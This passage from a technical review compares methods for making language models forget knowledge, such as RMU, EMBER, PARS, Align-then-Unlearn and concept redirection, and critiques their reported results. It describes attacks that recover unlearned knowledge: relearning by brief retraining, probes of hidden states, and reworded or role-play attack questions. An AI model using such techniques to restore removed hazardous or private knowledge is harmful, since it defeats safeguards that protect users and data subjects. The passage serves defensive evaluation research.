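| Head trained | (3, 0, 1) | first and third | 0.95 | 0.75 |
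| Model trained | (0, 3, 1) | first and third | 0 | 0 |
| Head retrained | (0, 3, 1) | second and third | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Model trained again | (0, 0, 1) | second and third | 0 | 0 |

After the first round of model training, the loss is zero, but the information has only moved from the first coordinate to the second. The retrained head reads it there, so the model has to change again. In the last row, texts about King have the same hidden state as all other texts, so any new head must make the same prediction for both. If one training text in ten is about King, the best single prediction has a cosine of about 0.10 with the target, which is below the threshold.

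The second row shows the same kind of masking that Reisizadeh and colleagues described in a model's decoder, except that here it hides the information from the head. Their later method, PARS, also trains a model against an optimised probe of its hidden states.

A real model is unlikely to reach the last row exactly. Different prompts almost always give different hidden states, so a sufficiently powerful head could still detect that a prompt mentions King. Training can only defeat heads of a certain size, trained for a certain time. Xu and colleagues similarly warn against mistaking a model's trained resistance to one attack for broader protection.

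### What the target phrase covers

The embedding makes the loss less dependent on the wording of the continuation, but not on the wording of the prompt. The model is still trained on particular texts, and the hinge loss doesn't require it to treat unseen questions the same way. Forgetting will carry over to a new question only if the model answers it using the same internal representation of the concept that it used for the training texts. The assumption that it does is the weakest step in the general argument for deleting representations.

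The loss also fits some facts better than others. When the question is "Who wrote The Shining?", the answer is the target phrase, so the predicted embedding should be very close to the target. When the prompt is "Stephen King was born in the year", the continuation is "1947". The similarity between the date's embedding and the target may already be below the threshold, in which case the loss would be zero at the position where the model outputs the fact. The model would then lose the fact only if training at other positions had damaged its representation of King more generally.

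Even a retain-only model that had never encountered Stephen King could make predictions that resemble the target phrase. Given a page about him, it could predict that the next sentence would be about him too, since his name is on the page. Pushing the similarity far below that model's level is a form of over-unlearning. That level would be the natural choice for $\tau$, but nobody has a retain-only model for people this famous.

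Deletion can also remove neighbour knowledge, which is related information that should stay. A sentence about the cast of the film of *The Shining* is not about King, but its embedding may be fairly close to his. Because cosine similarity is continuous, deletion requires a threshold to separate what goes from what stays. A threshold low enough to catch indirect references to King could easily also catch sentences about the actor who plays Jack Torrance.

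### The RWKU experiment

Spohn and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using 15 of the famous people in RWKU. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 64% at all three stopping points they report.

The table shows the stopping point with the strongest forgetting. The other rows are figures published by Jin and colleagues, which Spohn and colleagues used for comparison. All scores are ROUGE-L recall, which should be low in the first three columns and high in the last.

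| Method | Fill in the blank | Plain questions | Attack questions | Neighbours, fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 47.1 | 47.4 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.8 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 49.7 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 25.0 | 19.1 | 29.9 | 41.4 |
| Align-then-Unlearn | 13.5 | 15.3 | 25.9 | 41.5 |

Align-then-Unlearn has the lowest score on fill-in-the-blank sentences, 13.5%, which is 4.3 points below gradient ascent. On plain questions it scores 15.3%, slightly worse than gradient ascent's 14.3%. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the plain-question score as 13.5%, the table's figure for fill-in-the-blank sentences, which makes the method appear to beat gradient ascent on plain questions too.

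Robustness to rephrasing is the main reason to work with embeddings, so the attack questions matter most. The method scores 25.9 on them, against 26.3 for gradient ascent and 27.3 for NPO (lower is better). RWKU has 6,984 attack questions for 200 people, or about 35 each, so there are around 520 for 15 people. With an average score near 26, sampling error could be almost two points even if the questions were independent, and more if questions about the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The 0.4-point lead over gradient ascent is therefore no evidence of greater robustness, and the 1.4-point lead over NPO is very weak evidence.

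A fairer way to test whether forgetting depends on a question's form is to compare scores on plain and attack questions. After Align-then-Unlearn, the model kept 32% of its original score on plain questions and 46% on attack questions, compared with 30% and 47% after gradient ascent and 36% and 49% after NPO. All three methods are less effective under attack, and Align-then-Unlearn loses about as much of its effect as NPO, which works on output probabilities.

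The attack score is an imperfect measure of how well a method withstands rephrasing, because Jin and colleagues combine nine types of question in it. Some change the wording or language, for example by replacing names with aliases or by asking in French, German or Spanish. Others keep the question the same and add an instruction, a role to play or background information. A method that does well only on the reworded questions could get the same combined score as one that does well only on the rest. Separate results for aliases, translations and questions whose answer is the target's name would show much more clearly whether the embedding helps.

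### The cost to neighbours

At the same stopping point, Align-then-Unlearn lowered the score for neighbour knowledge from 56.2 to 41.5, a loss of 14.7 points, compared with 6.5 for gradient ascent and 5.7 for NPO. It damaged neighbour knowledge about as much as DPO did, but removed considerably more of the target knowledge. Part of its advantage on fill-in-the-blank sentences may come from more aggressive training. Gradient ascent might also reach 13.5 if trained until its neighbour score fell to 41.5. Testing this would require comparing the methods at the same neighbour score.

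Related sentences having similar embeddings could explain the loss of neighbour knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanation. Gradient ascent and DPO also damage neighbour knowledge, and neither uses sentence embeddings.

The stable MMLU score is only partly reassuring. In Jin and colleagues' results for Phi-3, gradient ascent and NPO also left MMLU at about 64%, so the score doesn't distinguish Align-then-Unlearn from those methods. The ORT results also showed that a multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss serious damage.

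### How far the comparison can be trusted

Jin and colleagues averaged their results over 100 people, and Spohn and colleagues averaged theirs over 15. This difference affects comparisons with the "before" row as well as with the other methods. The model may have known more or less about those 15 people and their neighbours than about the larger group, so the true fall in neighbour knowledge could be larger or smaller than 14.7 points. Scores for the same 15 people before and after unlearning would remove this uncertainty.

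Spohn and colleagues also chose when to stop training by the forget score, which is one of the results they report. The score goes up and down during training, so stopping when it is low makes the method look slightly better than it is. The problem is less serious for the neighbour knowledge scores, which were not used to decide when to stop.

Spohn and colleagues copied the other methods' results from the RWKU benchmark paper, which adds to the doubt. They adjusted their own method to each person, while the other methods kept the settings from that paper. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that RWKU's creators ran a large search for good settings, but it still searched over learning rates again for every method in its own experiments. It also points out that the benchmark left out important alternatives such as GradDiff. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) concludes that a fair ranking requires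 retuning each method for the setting being tested, and does so for all the methods it compares.

Results from a single model are weak evidence for ranking methods on RWKU. Refusal tuning worked very well on plain questions with Llama 3 but barely changed Phi-3's score, from 47.4 to 46.6. Align-then-Unlearn could also perform much better or much worse on a different model.

### Choosing a layer and a threshold

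The head can read the hidden states of any layer, and the choice of layer makes a large difference. In one test, the score for Warren Buffett after unlearning was 54% with one layer and 12% with another. The 54% score is above the model's average before unlearning, so unlearning with that layer may have removed hardly any knowledge.

The layer matters partly because the hinge loss changes only the weights that help produce the hidden state the head reads. If the head reads a middle layer, the later layers receive no training signal and may still be able to use whatever information gets through. If the head reads the last layer, all the layers can change, but the model may learn to hide the concept only at the end.

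Other experiments do not identify one best layer to target. Jin and colleagues trained four consecutive layers of Llama 3 at a time and found that changing early layers gave better forgetting without harming neighbouring knowledge. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead found better forgetting at the last layer, using a method that pulls hidden states towards those of uncertain or refusing replies. On TOFU, a measure of how easily the forgotten text could be extracted was about 0.50 when they targeted the first layer, 0.49 for a middle layer and 0.18 for the last. The two studies are not directly comparable, since one chose which weights to train and the other chose which hidden states to target. Align-then-Unlearn is closer to the second study but has a different goal, and one result for Warren Buffett is not enough to show which layer is best.

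The threshold $\tau$ also needs tuning for each target, because sentence embeddings are not spread evenly around every phrase. A cosine of 0.2 may mean "unrelated" for one name and "loosely connected" for another. To tune $\tau$, the developer has to check how much the model still knows about the target and its neighbours, which requires questions with known answers. Needing these questions reduces the practical benefit of starting from only a phrase, and tuning every threshold would burden a company with thousands of deletion requests.

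### Private people and exact strings

The text encoder must have learned something about the concept during training. Spohn and colleagues give this as one reason TOFU suits their method less well, because the encoder never learned about TOFU's fictional authors. It can match an author's name to the same name elsewhere, but it has no basis for placing a description of the author's novels near that name when the description doesn't mention it.

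The same would apply to most private individuals likely to ask for deletion. A developer could train the encoder on the person's data first, but that would put the data into a second model to remove it from the first. Avoiding TOFU also left the experiment without TOFU's retain-only model for comparison, so it can't show how close the method came to removing the knowledge completely.

Spohn and colleagues did not test exact strings, such as passwords. Sentence embeddings are poorly suited to removing these, because they represent meaning and a random password has almost none. Two different passwords may have very similar embeddings, so a threshold that removed one could affect every string that looks like a password. The model might also still reproduce the right characters if the head's prediction represented only "some kind of code". Output-level training has an advantage when the exact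 wording is secret, because it acts on the tokens themselves.

The method's resistance to attacks on hidden states is also untested. Spohn and colleagues hypothesize that it may help against some of them because the head can be attached to intermediate layers. The alternation gives some reason to expect this, since a probe trained after unlearning is a lot like one more retrained head. But the probe is trained to find specific facts, while the head measures general similarity to a name, so a model could pass the head's test and still fail the probe's.

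### Later references to the method

No independent replication of Align-then-Unlearn seems to have appeared by late 2026, and later papers tend to cite it without testing it. Tan and colleagues cite it as an example of using the model's internal signals to reduce the need for training data, but do not include it among the six methods they compare with their own. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having shown that embedding-based unlearning is more resilient to paraphrasing, but does not test the method. The table in the Align-then-Unlearn paper does not support a claim that strong.

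*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) has a test that would suit Align-then-Unlearn much better. It asks an unlearned eight-billion-parameter Llama model about people through rephrased and indirect questions, sometimes without naming the person. Those questions would show whether deleting the embedding of "Stephen King" also removes what the model knows about the man who wrote *The Shining*. The paper compares its own method with four others, but not with Align-then-Unlearn.

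## What other ways are there to remove or block a concept inside the model?

Align-then-Unlearn defines the concept with a separate text encoder. Most other internal methods use only the language model's own vectors and weights. Some retrain the hidden states, some edit token embeddings or a single weight matrix, and some alter only the prompt.

### RMU: moving hidden states to a random point

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that later work is most often compared with. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. The developer draws a random vector $u$ and trains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces hidden states near a multiple of $u$. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, give the loss, which in slightly different notation is

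$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the hidden state in the model being trained and $h_0$ is the hidden state in the original model. $c$ sets how far out the target lies, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training keeps hidden states on the retain set close to their original values.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, the target is $(6, 8)$. A passage about *The Shining* starts at $(4, 1)$ and has a forget loss of $2^2 + 7^2 = 53$. A passage about *Carrie* starts at $(1, 3)$ and has a loss of 50. Training moves both towards $(6, 8)$, and the closer they get, the less the later layers can distinguish them. This loss has a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

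Fang and colleagues object that developers choose RMU's layers by trial and error. Their method, KUDA, chooses them with causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the original output of one component at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. KUDA then pushes hidden states away from where they started, without using a random target. Fang and colleagues report nearly complete removal, with the model losing 3.1% of its utility on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

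### How to run a relearning test

Further training can reverse the changes that unlearning made to a model's hidden states. A relearning test briefly retrains the unlearned model on related text and measures how much of the knowledge returns. If the text contains an answer, the model can learn it afresh rather than recover it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, follow Deeb and Roger's (2024) design. They split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, and unlearn both. They then retrain the model on the larger part, 80% of the material, and test it on the rest. If the subject were Stephen King, they would retrain on facts about some of his novels and ask about others. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, retrain on paragraphs about the concept that don't directly answer the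 test questions. Both designs are stricter than the one used by Reisizadeh and colleagues, who retrain on examples from the same forget set that they test.

Unlike Lee, Foote and colleagues' work on Korean, none of the three studies retrains a model that never had the knowledge. Such a model might learn something useful from related text alone, so the recovery figures are upper limits on how much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

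RMU did badly under both of the stricter designs. Xiao and colleagues found that RMU lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, but relearning raised it to 54.6%. Suslik and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War. RMU lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 22.8%, and relearning raised it to 70%. If guessing scores 25%, the relearned model had 91% of its original advantage over guessing in the first study and 76% in the second.

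Suslik and colleagues also tested the model on similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter. After RMU, accuracy on these subjects fell from 92.4% to 78.0% in multiple choice, and from 79.3% to 44.9% when the model had to write its own answers. As in the ORT results, multiple-choice accuracy understated much of the damage.

### Minor Component Unlearning: using the weaker directions

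Xiao and colleagues explain the quick recovery by looking at which directions unlearning changes. They ran forget-set text through Llama and applied principal component analysis to the vectors inside its MLPs, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. A few strong directions accounted for most of the variation, and all the unlearning losses they examined mainly changed these. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the weaker directions survived relearning better.

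Their theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ as roughly

$$1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $a$ is a constant. If $aT = 1$, relearning reverses 98% of the change along a direction with variance 4, and 4% along one with variance 0.04. The formula comes from a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the weights change little.

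Another, intuitive reason is that the retraining examples all push strong directions the same way, because those directions carry what many texts have in common. Examples about other facts give no consistent push to weak directions, which carry what is particular to one text.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the strong directions from a vector before computing the loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

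$v_0$ is the direction of the average vector, and the other directions are the strongest principal components. In the RMU version, the forget term becomes $\|P(h) - c\,u\|^2$. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 of 4,096 directions for computer security and 8 for biology.

They combined MCU with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) removes from each weight update the directions that many texts share. The table shows percent accuracy on the held-out questions after unlearning and then after relearning.

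| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
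| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |

MCU made almost no difference on the two WMDP subjects when added to RMU alone. It helped more when added to CIR, but CIR accounted for most of the improvement. On computer security, CIR lowered the relearned accuracy of MLP Breaking by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. SAM, the training addition meant to resist relearning, did better than MCU on computer security and worse on the other two subjects.

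The test sets are small. The computer security data has 203 questions, so the held-out fifth has about 41, and 5.6 points is two or three questions. The result's consistency is more persuasive. Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma and Qwen models, and adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning in all nine combinations of model and subject.

They also checked whether it matters which directions MCU removes. Relearned accuracy on computer security was 37.6% when they removed 32 random directions and 36.9% when they removed 32 from the middle of the ranking, both about the same as without MCU. This test supports their explanation better than the main comparison does, because only the choice of directions changed.

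In a harsher test, they retrained each unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal vectors. This raised accuracy on computer security from 25.2% to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 19.1% to 35.8% for MLP Breaking with CIR, and from 25.8% to 28.7% when MCU was added. This attack is unrealistic, because anyone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one.

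The best combination lowered the MMLU score only from 65.1% before unlearning to 64.7%, while RMU with MCU lowered it to 49.3%. Xiao and colleagues did not test reworded questions or neighbour knowledge.

### EMBER: editing token embeddings

RMU trains a few layers in the middle of the network and leaves the token embeddings unchanged. In Gemma's embeddings, "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort" share a direction, and the model can still use that link after unlearning. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this makes relearning easier, so their method, EMBER (embedding erasure), removes the shared direction.

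EMBER collects the tokens that occur in 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral sentences. It then approximates the embedding $e_t$ of each token $t$ as a weighted sum of shared features $z_i$, and allows each feature to contribute to only 1% of the tokens. A feature belongs to the concept if its average weight is more than twice as large on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model also has to confirm that the feature's tokens fit the concept. If $F$ is the set of features that pass, the edit is

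$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in token $t$.

Suppose the embedding of "Hogwarts" is $(2, 1)$, where the first coordinate represents Harry Potter and the second represents places. With $\delta = 1$ the result is $(0, 1)$, which removes the Harry Potter feature exactly. With $\delta = 50$ it is $(-98, 1)$. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200 and found that forgetting improved quickly until about 50 on Gemma and levelled off between 50 and 100 on Llama. At such values, EMBER goes beyond deleting the feature and pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction, probably to where no ordinary token lies.

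The direction of EMBER's edits to the embeddings still matters. Used alone on Llama, EMBER lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding lowered it only to 69.6%, and adding random noise scaled to EMBER's edits lowered it to 76.9%.

Suslik and colleagues designed EMBER to be added to methods that edit the MLPs. One such method, CRISP, trains the model to suppress internal features that are active on text about the concept but not on neutral text. Another, their own method SNMF, finds features in the MLPs using a factorisation similar to EMBER's and removes them from the weights. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent, averaged over the 18 concepts.

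| Method | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after relearning | Written answers | Written answers on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.4 | – | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 4.2 | 44.9 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 8.1 | 56.4 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 43.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 10.8 | 56.0 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 6.7 | 56.1 |

EMBER greatly lowered relearned accuracy, from 70% to 47% after RMU and from 76% to 52% after CRISP. Combining EMBER with SNMF gave the lowest relearned accuracy, 35%. In a repeat with five concepts and five random seeds, relearned accuracy was 67.9% for RMU, 54.2% for SNMF and 40.8% for SNMF with EMBER, so SNMF accounted for about half of the combination's improvement over RMU.

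Written answers are an exception to the consistent gains across task formats that Suslik and colleagues report in their abstract. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised the share of correct written answers about the concept from 4.8% to 10.8%, and adding it to RMU raised it from 4.2% to 8.1%. Answers about similar subjects also improved, probably because Suslik and colleagues retuned the settings for each combination and EMBER allowed the other method to do less damage. CRISP alone left the model unable to answer more than half of the questions on similar subjects, so some of its low score on the concept may reflect general damage.

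CRISP's results also depend on the format used to choose its settings. On eight of the concepts, its multiple-choice accuracy was 38.3% when the settings were chosen using multiple-choice questions and 61.0% when they were chosen using written answers. Adding EMBER in the second case lowered the accuracy to 38.2%. A method that works on internal features can therefore still acquire form-dependent bias through tuning.

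EMBER changes at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. After EMBER and SNMF were used together to erase Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. The side effects fall on words closely tied to the concept. After the two methods erased Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose correctly but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

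The edits cover only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain accessible through tokens of other languages. Spelling out a name letter by letter would probably avoid the edited tokens too.

### PARS: training against probes

With EMBER and MCU, the directions to change are chosen in advance, whereas PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression) locates the information during training. PARS builds on the argument by Reisizadeh and colleagues that a model can keep an answer in its hidden states even when the answer doesn't appear in its output.

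At each of several layers, a probe $\phi$ learns to predict the forget-set text from the hidden states. If $L_p(\theta, \phi)$ is the sum of the probes' prediction losses over a set of layers $\Lambda$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \Big[L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|\Lambda|}\,L_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big], \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L_p(\theta, \phi)$$

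$L_f$ is the NPO loss, and $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The minus sign lowers the model's loss when even the best probe predicts badly.

In gradient ascent, a term of this kind can grow without limit, but the inner minimisation prevents this in principle. A probe can always give every token the same probability, whatever the hidden state, so the best probe's average loss per token can't exceed the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. This limit may not hold if the probes don't keep up with changes in the model during training.

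Reisizadeh and colleagues used four layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for TOFU and four layers of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the news articles in MUSE. The scores in the table measure leakage, so lower is better. The rows for 64 samples show the worst leak among 64 answers to the same question.

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, one answer | 26.7 | 18.6 | – | 13.0 |
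| TOFU, 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | – | 73.7 |
| TOFU, after relearning | – | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| News text, one answer | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| News text, after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| News questions, one answer | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| News questions, after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| News, 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |

PARS improves most clearly on news text after relearning, where it scores 35% lower than SAM. On TOFU, PARS leaks less than NPO at first but just as much after relearning. Repeated sampling still brings out most of what the original model leaked.

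These figures are much weaker than those in the paper's introduction, which claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples, and 61% less recovered news text than SAM. The results tables show a TOFU score of 13.0, where zero would be perfect forgetting, and a reduction in leakage of about 13% over 64 samples.

PARS seems to over-unlearn, which can itself reveal which text was unlearned. The evidence is a result that the paper counts as a success. On TOFU, a membership test, which looks for signs that a passage was in the training data, gave a score of −1.8 before unlearning, between −3.1 and −6.3 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. The test compares the least likely tokens of a passage with the model's other predictions at the same positions, so the PARS model assigns the forgotten text an extremely low probability. The paper gives no score for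 a model trained only on the retained data, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near −104.6.

The probe evidence also has a gap. For a question about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, a probe on layer 28 produced the right answer after three other methods and an irrelevant phrase after PARS. But layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS had trained against, so probes on other layers, or of a different kind, would be a fairer test.

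PARS added about two hours to training in each experiment and increased memory use by 15% to 50%. On questions about retained news, the model scored 55.2 before unlearning, 41.8 after NPO and 41.7 with PARS, so the extra term did little further harm there.

### Rank-One Concept Redirection: changing whom a name refers to

Another way to block a concept is to leave it in the model but stop its name from leading to it. Rank-One Concept Redirection, by Ye and colleagues, makes the model process one person's name as if it were another's. It needs no training and changes a single matrix in one layer.

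The method treats an MLP as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP turns its input into a vector called a key, and the second half, a matrix $W$, turns the key into a value that it adds to the hidden state. To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, the example in the paper, Ye and colleagues go through three steps:

1. They run five sentences that contain King's name and average the keys at its last token. The result is $k_f$, and the matrix currently turns it into the value $v_f = Wk_f$.
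2. They average the hidden states for each name, $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump, and set a new value $v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$.
3. They change $W$ so that $k_f$ gives roughly $v_r$ and other keys give the same values as before.

The third step uses a projection $P$ onto directions that the keys of ordinary text do not use, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. Their solution simplifies to

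$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_r - v_f)\,(Pk_f)^\top}{1 + s}, \qquad s = k_f^\top P k_f$$

For King's key, the output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the new value, or 80% if $s = 4$. The output does not change for a key that lies entirely in the directions of ordinary text. The edit therefore works well only if the name's key has a large component outside those directions.

On Llama3, the edit beat the four output-level methods in every ORT format on the forget set. The probability of the correct answer to plain questions fell from 46.1% to 13.1%, and on the retain set no format's score fell by more than 7.8%. One edit took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO, but this excludes the Wikipedia computation, which is done once per model.

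Ye and colleagues proposed the method as a step towards unlearning that does not depend on form, but its effect still varies by format. Multiple-choice scores fell from 71.5% to 54.0%, which is 38% of the way to guessing, compared with 31% for gradient ascent. The model lost 71% of its score on plain questions but 29% on the same questions with spelled-out answers. The method causes more forgetting than gradient ascent in every format, but the imbalance between formats is only slightly smaller.

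The edit may also miss questions that don't name King, because King's name in the prompt triggers it. The questions about him that Ye and colleagues print all contain his name. If asked "Who wrote the novel set in the Overlook Hotel?", the model may well answer "Stephen King".

A redirected model also makes false statements about a real person. After King's name was redirected to Trump, the model gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. For a private individual who asked for deletion, confident falsehoods could be worse than the original facts. Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives that don't use another person's identity. Redirecting the name to random noise worked slightly less well. Redirecting it to a vector that triggers a refusal worked better on some formats, but the results varied more between formats.

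They ran no probe or relearning test. Every other weight is unchanged, so the model presumably still stores most of its information about King.

### Blocking the concept at the prompt

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. The embedding-corrupted prompts method (2024) uses a separate classifier to detect prompts about the subject to be forgotten, then adds noise to their token embeddings so that the model receives a garbled question. In-context unlearning adds instructions or examples to the prompt that steer the model away from the knowledge. Soft-prompt unlearning does the same with trained vectors placed before the user's text.

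These methods are cheap and easy to undo, so they suit a company that runs the model on its own servers and expects many requests. They offer no protection once someone else has the weights. A classifier can also miss a question that describes the novelist without naming him, or flag a harmless question about the film's cast.

Prompting a model to act as if it had forgotten something doesn't make its probabilities match those of a model that never learned it. When the task is to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, Forget Quality falls to 0.006 for in-context unlearning and 0.001 for soft-prompt unlearning, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Part of the drop from tasks with fewer authors to forget may be statistical.

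### Which tests each method has faced

The last column gives scores before and after unlearning, on questions about similar subjects if the researchers asked any. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Rewording | Probe | Relearning | Cost in neighbour knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Hidden states | Strong on WMDP, weaker across languages | Conflicting results | Most knowledge returned | 79.3 → 44.9 (written answers, Llama) |
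| Minor Component Unlearning | Weaker directions in hidden states | Not tested | Not tested | Small gain with RMU, larger with CIR | Not tested |
| EMBER | Token embeddings | Question format only | Not tested | Large gain when added to RMU or CRISP | 79.3 → 71.9 alone, 56.4 with RMU |
| PARS | Hidden states at several layers | Not tested | Tested with the kind of probe used in training | Better than SAM on news, level with NPO on TOFU | Not tested separately; retained news 55.2 → 41.7 |
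| Rank-One Concept Redirection | One matrix in one layer | Four formats, uneven results | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested separately; retain set down by at most 7.8% |
| Align-then-Unlearn | Hidden states, through predicted sentence embeddings | About as weak as NPO | Not tested | Not tested | 56.2 → 41.5 |
| Prompt-level methods | The prompt only | Depends on recognising the subject | Weights unchanged | Weights unchanged | Depends on false alarms |

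## What changes when the model is an agent with memory and tools?

A model on its own can answer only from its weights and the prompt. An agent also has memory that lasts across sessions, tools, or both, so it can still answer correctly after unlearning removes a fact from its weights. Lin and colleagues list three sources an agent can draw a fact from: its weights, its stored memory and its tools.

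### One fact, three routes

In TOFU, the mother of the invented author Raven Marais was a zoologist. A model trained on TOFU holds this fact in its weights. If a user also mentions it in conversation, an agent may save the conversation, extract a short record from it, and later work the record into a summary of what it knows about Marais. The software indexes sentence embeddings of these texts so that the agent can search them. It may also cache a reply that mentions the zoologist, to answer repeat questions faster. Even without a stored copy, the agent can find the fact by searching the web or querying a database.

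Memory is easier to clean than weights in one respect. An operator can find and erase a separate record, and then no wording of the question will retrieve it. The difficulty is that other copies of the fact may exist. Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while the fact remains available in another.

In a June 2026 audit that Xu and colleagues summarise, Lei and colleagues planted invented strings in 50 long chat histories, deleted the raw records, and tried to extract the strings from the agent. When the agent also kept summaries of key facts, leakage from the memory layer that leaked most was still 0.20 with Gemma 3 and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the summaries after the deletion roughly halved this, to 0.11 and 0.10. Only purging every affected item, or overwriting it with a deletion marker, brought leakage to zero.

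Tools pose a different problem because the agent needs its search engine for other questions. ToolDelete makes a model forget how to use chosen tools. According to Xu and colleagues, it lowered performance with those tools from 75.7 to 28.7 and left performance with the others at about 73. But ToolDelete removes a skill rather than a fact, and it doesn't delete any files or messages that earlier tool calls produced.

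### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind *Erasing Without Remembering*) argues that a fact removed from only the agent's memory or only the model's weights can return from the other, a process it calls backflow. If the weights still hold a trace of the fact, the model can produce it in a reply, which the agent may save as a new memory. If the memory still holds the fact, retrieval puts it back into the prompt, and it can re-enter the weights when a developer next updates the model. The paper's method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, therefore cleans the memory first and then trains the weights.

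The memory step uses a graph that records which items the agent derived from which. Its nodes are raw memories $M$, summaries $S$, reflections $R$ (the agent's notes on its own experience) and knowledge-graph entries $K$. For a set of memories to forget, $D_F$, everything derived from them is

$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F) = \{v \in S \cup R \cup K : m \leadsto v \text{ for some } m \in D_F\}$$

where $m \leadsto v$ means that a chain of derivations leads from $m$ to $v$. A deletion then runs as follows:

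1. The system adds the memories to a blocklist, which takes them out of search results at once.
2. It follows the graph to the derived items and lowers a counter on each shared item that loses a source.
3. It removes items whose counter has reached zero and marks affected reflections as outdated.
4. It deletes the memories and their vectors, and rebuilds the index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.

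The formal definition and the procedure give different results for shared items. Suppose a summary of Raven Marais draws on one record about the mother's profession and another about a prize, and someone asks the agent to forget the first. The formal definition requires deleting the whole summary, including the prize. The procedure lowers the counter from 2 to 1 and keeps the summary, which may still describe the mother as a zoologist. The procedure is safe only if the system also rewrites the summary properly, and in Lei and colleagues' audit, rewriting left about half the leakage.

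The weight step trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set:

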